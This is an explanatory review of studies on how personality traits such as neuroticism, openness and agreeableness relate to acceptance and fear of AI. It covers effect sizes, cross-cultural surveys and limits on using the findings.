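Personality explains little of the variation in people's attitudes toward AI. In the 2022 survey, neuroticism accounted for about 2 percent of the variance in fear of AI. In two studies by other teams, the five traits together added between 4 and 10 percent. Most teams find that agreeable and open people view AI somewhat more favourably. They agree less about neuroticism, and hardly at all about extraversion and conscientiousness.

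### What a correlation of 0.14 means

Sindermann and colleagues called the links they found small. The sums below are not in their paper, but they follow from its figures.

The correlation between neuroticism and fear of AI was 0.14 in both countries. Squaring that figure shows that neuroticism accounts for about 2 percent of the variance in fear. If scores follow a bell curve, someone in the upper half for neuroticism has only about a 54 percent chance of being in the upper half for fear.

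Adding the other traits explains little more of the variance in attitudes. In the Chinese sample, the whole model, including age, explains roughly 6 percent of the variance in acceptance and 3 percent in fear. These figures come from multiplying each predictor's regression coefficient by its correlation with the attitude and adding up the results.

Correcting for the limited reliability of the questionnaires raises the correlation a little. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas:

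- **Germany:** 0.14 / √(0.86 × 0.74) ≈ 0.18
- **China:** 0.14 / √(0.71 × 0.55) ≈ 0.22

These corrected correlations still explain only 3 and 5 percent of the variance. Applying the same correction to the top of each 95 percent confidence interval gives about 0.30 and 0.33, which would leave around 90 percent of the variance unexplained. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two questionnaires are unrelated. If some people describe both themselves and the world gloomily, the true link could be weaker than these correlations suggest.

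*The darker side of positive AI attitudes* reports an alpha of 0.77 for the fear score. With that alpha, the uncorrected Chinese correlation would have been about 0.17.

The German and Chinese samples differed in average acceptance by about 1.2 standard deviations, a much larger effect than any of these links. Openness was the trait most closely linked to acceptance in China, but two Chinese participants four standard deviations apart in openness, close to the full range, would differ in acceptance by only about 0.8 standard deviations. Some of the gap between the samples may come from differences in age, student status or use of the answer scale rather than nationality.

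### Students and AI writing tools

The largest body of evidence concerns students. Li (2026), in *Personality, culture, and AI writing tool acceptance*, pooled 44 studies of 14,594 university students in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to more precise results. The studies measured how useful and easy to use students found ChatGPT and similar tools, and whether they intended to use them, but did not measure fear.

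All five traits correlated with acceptance of these tools, from 0.31 for openness to -0.22 for neuroticism. Most correlations are larger than in the 2022 survey. Li's explanation is that students see writing as part of who they are, so letting a machine help with it engages their curiosity and anxiety more than other software does. Another possible reason is that people answer more consistently about a tool they know than about AI in general.

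One of Montag's main findings, from the 2022 survey, was that openness mattered in China but not in Germany. Li found that openness correlated with acceptance more strongly in Western Europe (0.34) than in East Asia (0.21). Li compared students with students, which the 2022 survey did not, so the earlier difference between China and Germany probably does not reflect a general difference between East and West. Li suggests that people in individualist countries follow their own inclinations more, while elsewhere teachers and classmates have more influence on whether a student adopts a tool.

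These figures need checking, though. The article identifies the 44 studies only by code number, so it does not show which studies they are or whether any come from Montag's group. Its account of the method is also inconsistent. Li excluded 15 studies for reporting only regression coefficients, but converted 17 of the 187 results from regression coefficients in studies that, according to the article, reported no correlations for those results. There were also signs that small studies had inflated the result for openness, and correcting for this lowered it to 0.28.

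### Surveys about AI in general

Other teams have also asked about AI as a whole, as Montag does. In *Attitudes towards AI*, Jan-Philipp Stein and colleagues surveyed 298 US adults with the ATTARI-12 after publicly registering a prediction for each of the Big Five traits. *GAAIS-J* (2025) used a Japanese version of the GAAIS to ask about generative AI. *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* (2026) gave the GAAIS to 253 medical students in China.

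The table shows how each trait correlated with acceptance or positive attitudes in these three surveys and in Li's meta-analysis.

| Trait | Li, students | *Attitudes towards AI*, US | *GAAIS-J*, Japan | Medical students, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.30 | -0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.09 | -0.03 |
| Agreeableness | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
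| Neuroticism | -0.22 | -0.07 | -0.17 | -0.04 |

Schepman and Rodway (2022) ran a stricter test in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*. They surveyed 300 UK adults and controlled for the other traits as well as age, gender, education, computer expertise, trust in people and distrust of corporations. They scored the negative statements in reverse, so a high score on them means a more forgiving view of AI's drawbacks. Montag did not co-write this study or the American one.

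**Agreeableness** gives the most consistent results. All four correlations in the table are positive and of similar size, and the correlation in the Chinese half of the 2022 survey was 0.17. Of the five American predictions, only the one about agreeableness held up. British participants high in agreeableness were more forgiving of AI's drawbacks (a coefficient of 0.13) but no more enthusiastic about its benefits. Stein and colleagues think trust is the reason, because most people cannot judge how an AI system works and have to rely on the good intentions of those who build it.

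**Openness** also goes with favourable attitudes in all four columns. The link is weaker when researchers hold other characteristics constant. It just missed significance in the American study (0.11) and, for positive attitudes, in the British one (0.10). Two results in the same direction, both close to significance, fit a small real link better than no link. The German result for acceptance (-0.06) is the exception.

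Montag's team linked **neuroticism** to fear of AI or negative attitudes toward it, so these need separate figures. *GAAIS-J* reports a correlation of 0.14 between neuroticism and negative attitudes, the same as in Germany and China. Among the Chinese medical students, the correlation was -0.26, which means that more neurotic students had more negative attitudes if the scale was reverse-scored, as is usual. Talik, in *What Does the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence Depend On?*, also found that less neurotic people had more positive attitudes, in a sample of 922 Polish adults.

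The American and British studies found no significant link with neuroticism. The American correlation of -0.07 is weak evidence against a link, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about -0.18 to 0.04 and the ATTARI-12 does not score fear separately. The British result is harder to reconcile with a link. Neuroticism had a coefficient of 0.04 for forgiving views of AI's drawbacks, with an interval from about -0.09 to 0.16. This interval excludes a link as strong as the German one but just includes one as weak as the 0.08 that remained in China after controlling for other traits. Schepman and Rodway suggest that neurotic people may worry about more personal matters instead, such as relationships.

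Studies disagree on whether **extraversion** goes with positive or negative attitudes toward AI. In the British study, introverts were more positive about AI's benefits and more forgiving of its drawbacks (the coefficients for extraversion were -0.22 and -0.21). *Who Likes Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a survey of 1,530 South Korean adults, also linked extraversion to negative emotions about AI and a lower opinion of how well it works. But in *Big Five personality traits, attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence*, Przyborowska found that extraverts were more positive in a sample of 429 students of foreign languages.

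Schepman and Rodway think introverts like AI because it lets them avoid dealing with people. The GAAIS partly measures this preference directly, since one of its positive statements is about preferring an AI system to a human for routine transactions. This overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because introverts also scored as more forgiving on the negative statements, none of which is about avoiding people.

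The association with **conscientiousness** varies even more, from 0.30 in Japan to -0.21 among the Chinese medical students. Conscientious people might like AI because it makes them more productive, or dislike it because they cannot check its work, but neither explanation predicts both results.

In the American study, the Big Five together added 8 percentage points to the variance that age and gender explained. In the British study, they added 4.5 points for positive attitudes and 9.9 for negative ones. (The article prints the 4.5-point figure as 0.45 instead of 0.045, which cannot be right because the full model explains only 24.1 percent of the variance.) Distrust of corporations, with a coefficient of -0.32, predicted views of AI's drawbacks better than any of the five traits.

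### Does it depend on the kind of AI?

In Montag's IMPACT framework, personality is only one influence on attitudes toward AI, and its role may depend on the others. These include the AI system's modality (its form and how it operates) and the area where people use it, such as medicine or education.

*Shaping attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (2026), which Montag co-wrote, compares this framework with another research group's model and combines the two. The other model is called the Five-Factor-Model, but its factors are influences on attitudes toward AI, not the Big Five. The two groups worked separately, so their agreement on some influences gives those influences some support, though it doesn't establish how much each one matters.

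Researchers can test this interplay between personality and the kind of AI. In an invented example, neuroticism might correlate with fear at 0.25 for an AI that makes medical decisions and at 0.03 for one that recommends music. A questionnaire about AI in general might then give a correlation in between, which would hide the larger one for the systems that matter most.

Rahman, Alshakhsi and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Traits vs. AI Attitudes, Ethics, and Well-Being*, designed a study around this possibility. They examined acceptance and fear of AI among British and Arab participants while varying how autonomously the AI acts and how critical its task is. In another survey of 316 British and 323 Arab participants, some of the same researchers varied whether users could choose an alternative to the AI and whether other people already used and accepted it.

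Designs like these improve on asking about AI in general, but they need large samples to show that a correlation differs from one kind of AI to another. Raian Ali, who has co-written papers with Montag, worked on both studies, so they extend Montag's research programme but do not check it independently.

### Does personality come first?

Sindermann and colleagues' survey cannot establish causes, but they argue that because personality is stable, it probably shapes people's first attitudes toward AI rather than the reverse. They expect experience with a system to matter too after that.

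This argument makes it unlikely that opinions about AI change people's personalities, but it doesn't rule out a third factor that influences both. Familiarity with technology could be such a factor. British participants with more computer expertise viewed AI more favourably, and the 2022 survey did not measure familiarity with AI. A better test would measure people's traits before they first use an AI system, and their attitudes before and after.

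Another limit is that the team collected the 2022 survey data before ChatGPT came out in November of that year, when many participants may have known little of AI beyond voice assistants or science fiction. Sindermann and colleagues suggested that regular contact with AI might improve neurotic people's attitudes more than other people's. If so, the link between neuroticism and fear of AI should weaken as more people use it. The Japanese correlation of 0.14, for attitudes toward generative AI, suggests that the link has not disappeared, but we can't tell whether it has weakened because that study used a different questionnaire in a different country.

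Most of these studies used volunteers, students or members of online survey panels. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* instead drew on 3,270 adults who matched the German population in age, sex and federal state. In January 2025, anxiety about AI was highest among women, older people, the retired, the divorced or widowed, and people with little education. Student samples contain few people from most of these groups, so the same correlations may not hold for them.

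The higher anxiety among divorced and widowed people fits Montag's suggestion that a stable relationship protects against negative attitudes, but widowed people also tend to be older.

PsyPost's *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence* describes a survey of 562 people in which everyone in the Arab half of the sample lived in a Gulf state. Results from these wealthy countries may not apply to other Arab countries, such as Egypt or Morocco.

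### Are the links strong enough to use?

Sindermann and colleagues suggest that employers could identify people who are likely to fear AI and train them before they start working with it, which might also reduce accidents. They also suggest that organisations where people work closely with AI could use personalised strategies to encourage positive attitudes. They acknowledge that the links between personality and attitudes are small but think they could still be useful.

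A simple calculation suggests otherwise for the first proposal. Suppose an employer wants to reach the most fearful fifth of its staff and offers training to the most neurotic fifth. With a correlation of 0.14 and normally distributed scores, the training would reach about 26 percent of the most fearful staff, compared with 20 percent if the employer picked names at random.

The employer would do much better to ask staff directly whether they have concerns about AI. In Montag and Ali's study, a single question about negative attitudes correlated at 0.63 or more with the fear score. Employees would also avoid a personality test whose results their employer could misuse.

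Personalised strategies make sense only if an approach works better for some personalities than for others, and a correlation between a trait and an attitude is not evidence of that. Li makes similar proposals, such as low-pressure practice sessions for anxious students, but calls them speculative. An experiment could test the idea by randomly assigning people to practice sessions or ordinary training and checking whether neurotic people benefit more from the practice sessions than other people do.

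Both proposals also treat fear mainly as an obstacle. Stein and colleagues point out that objections to AI may be justified, and recommend that public education encourage people to think about AI's risks as well as its benefits.
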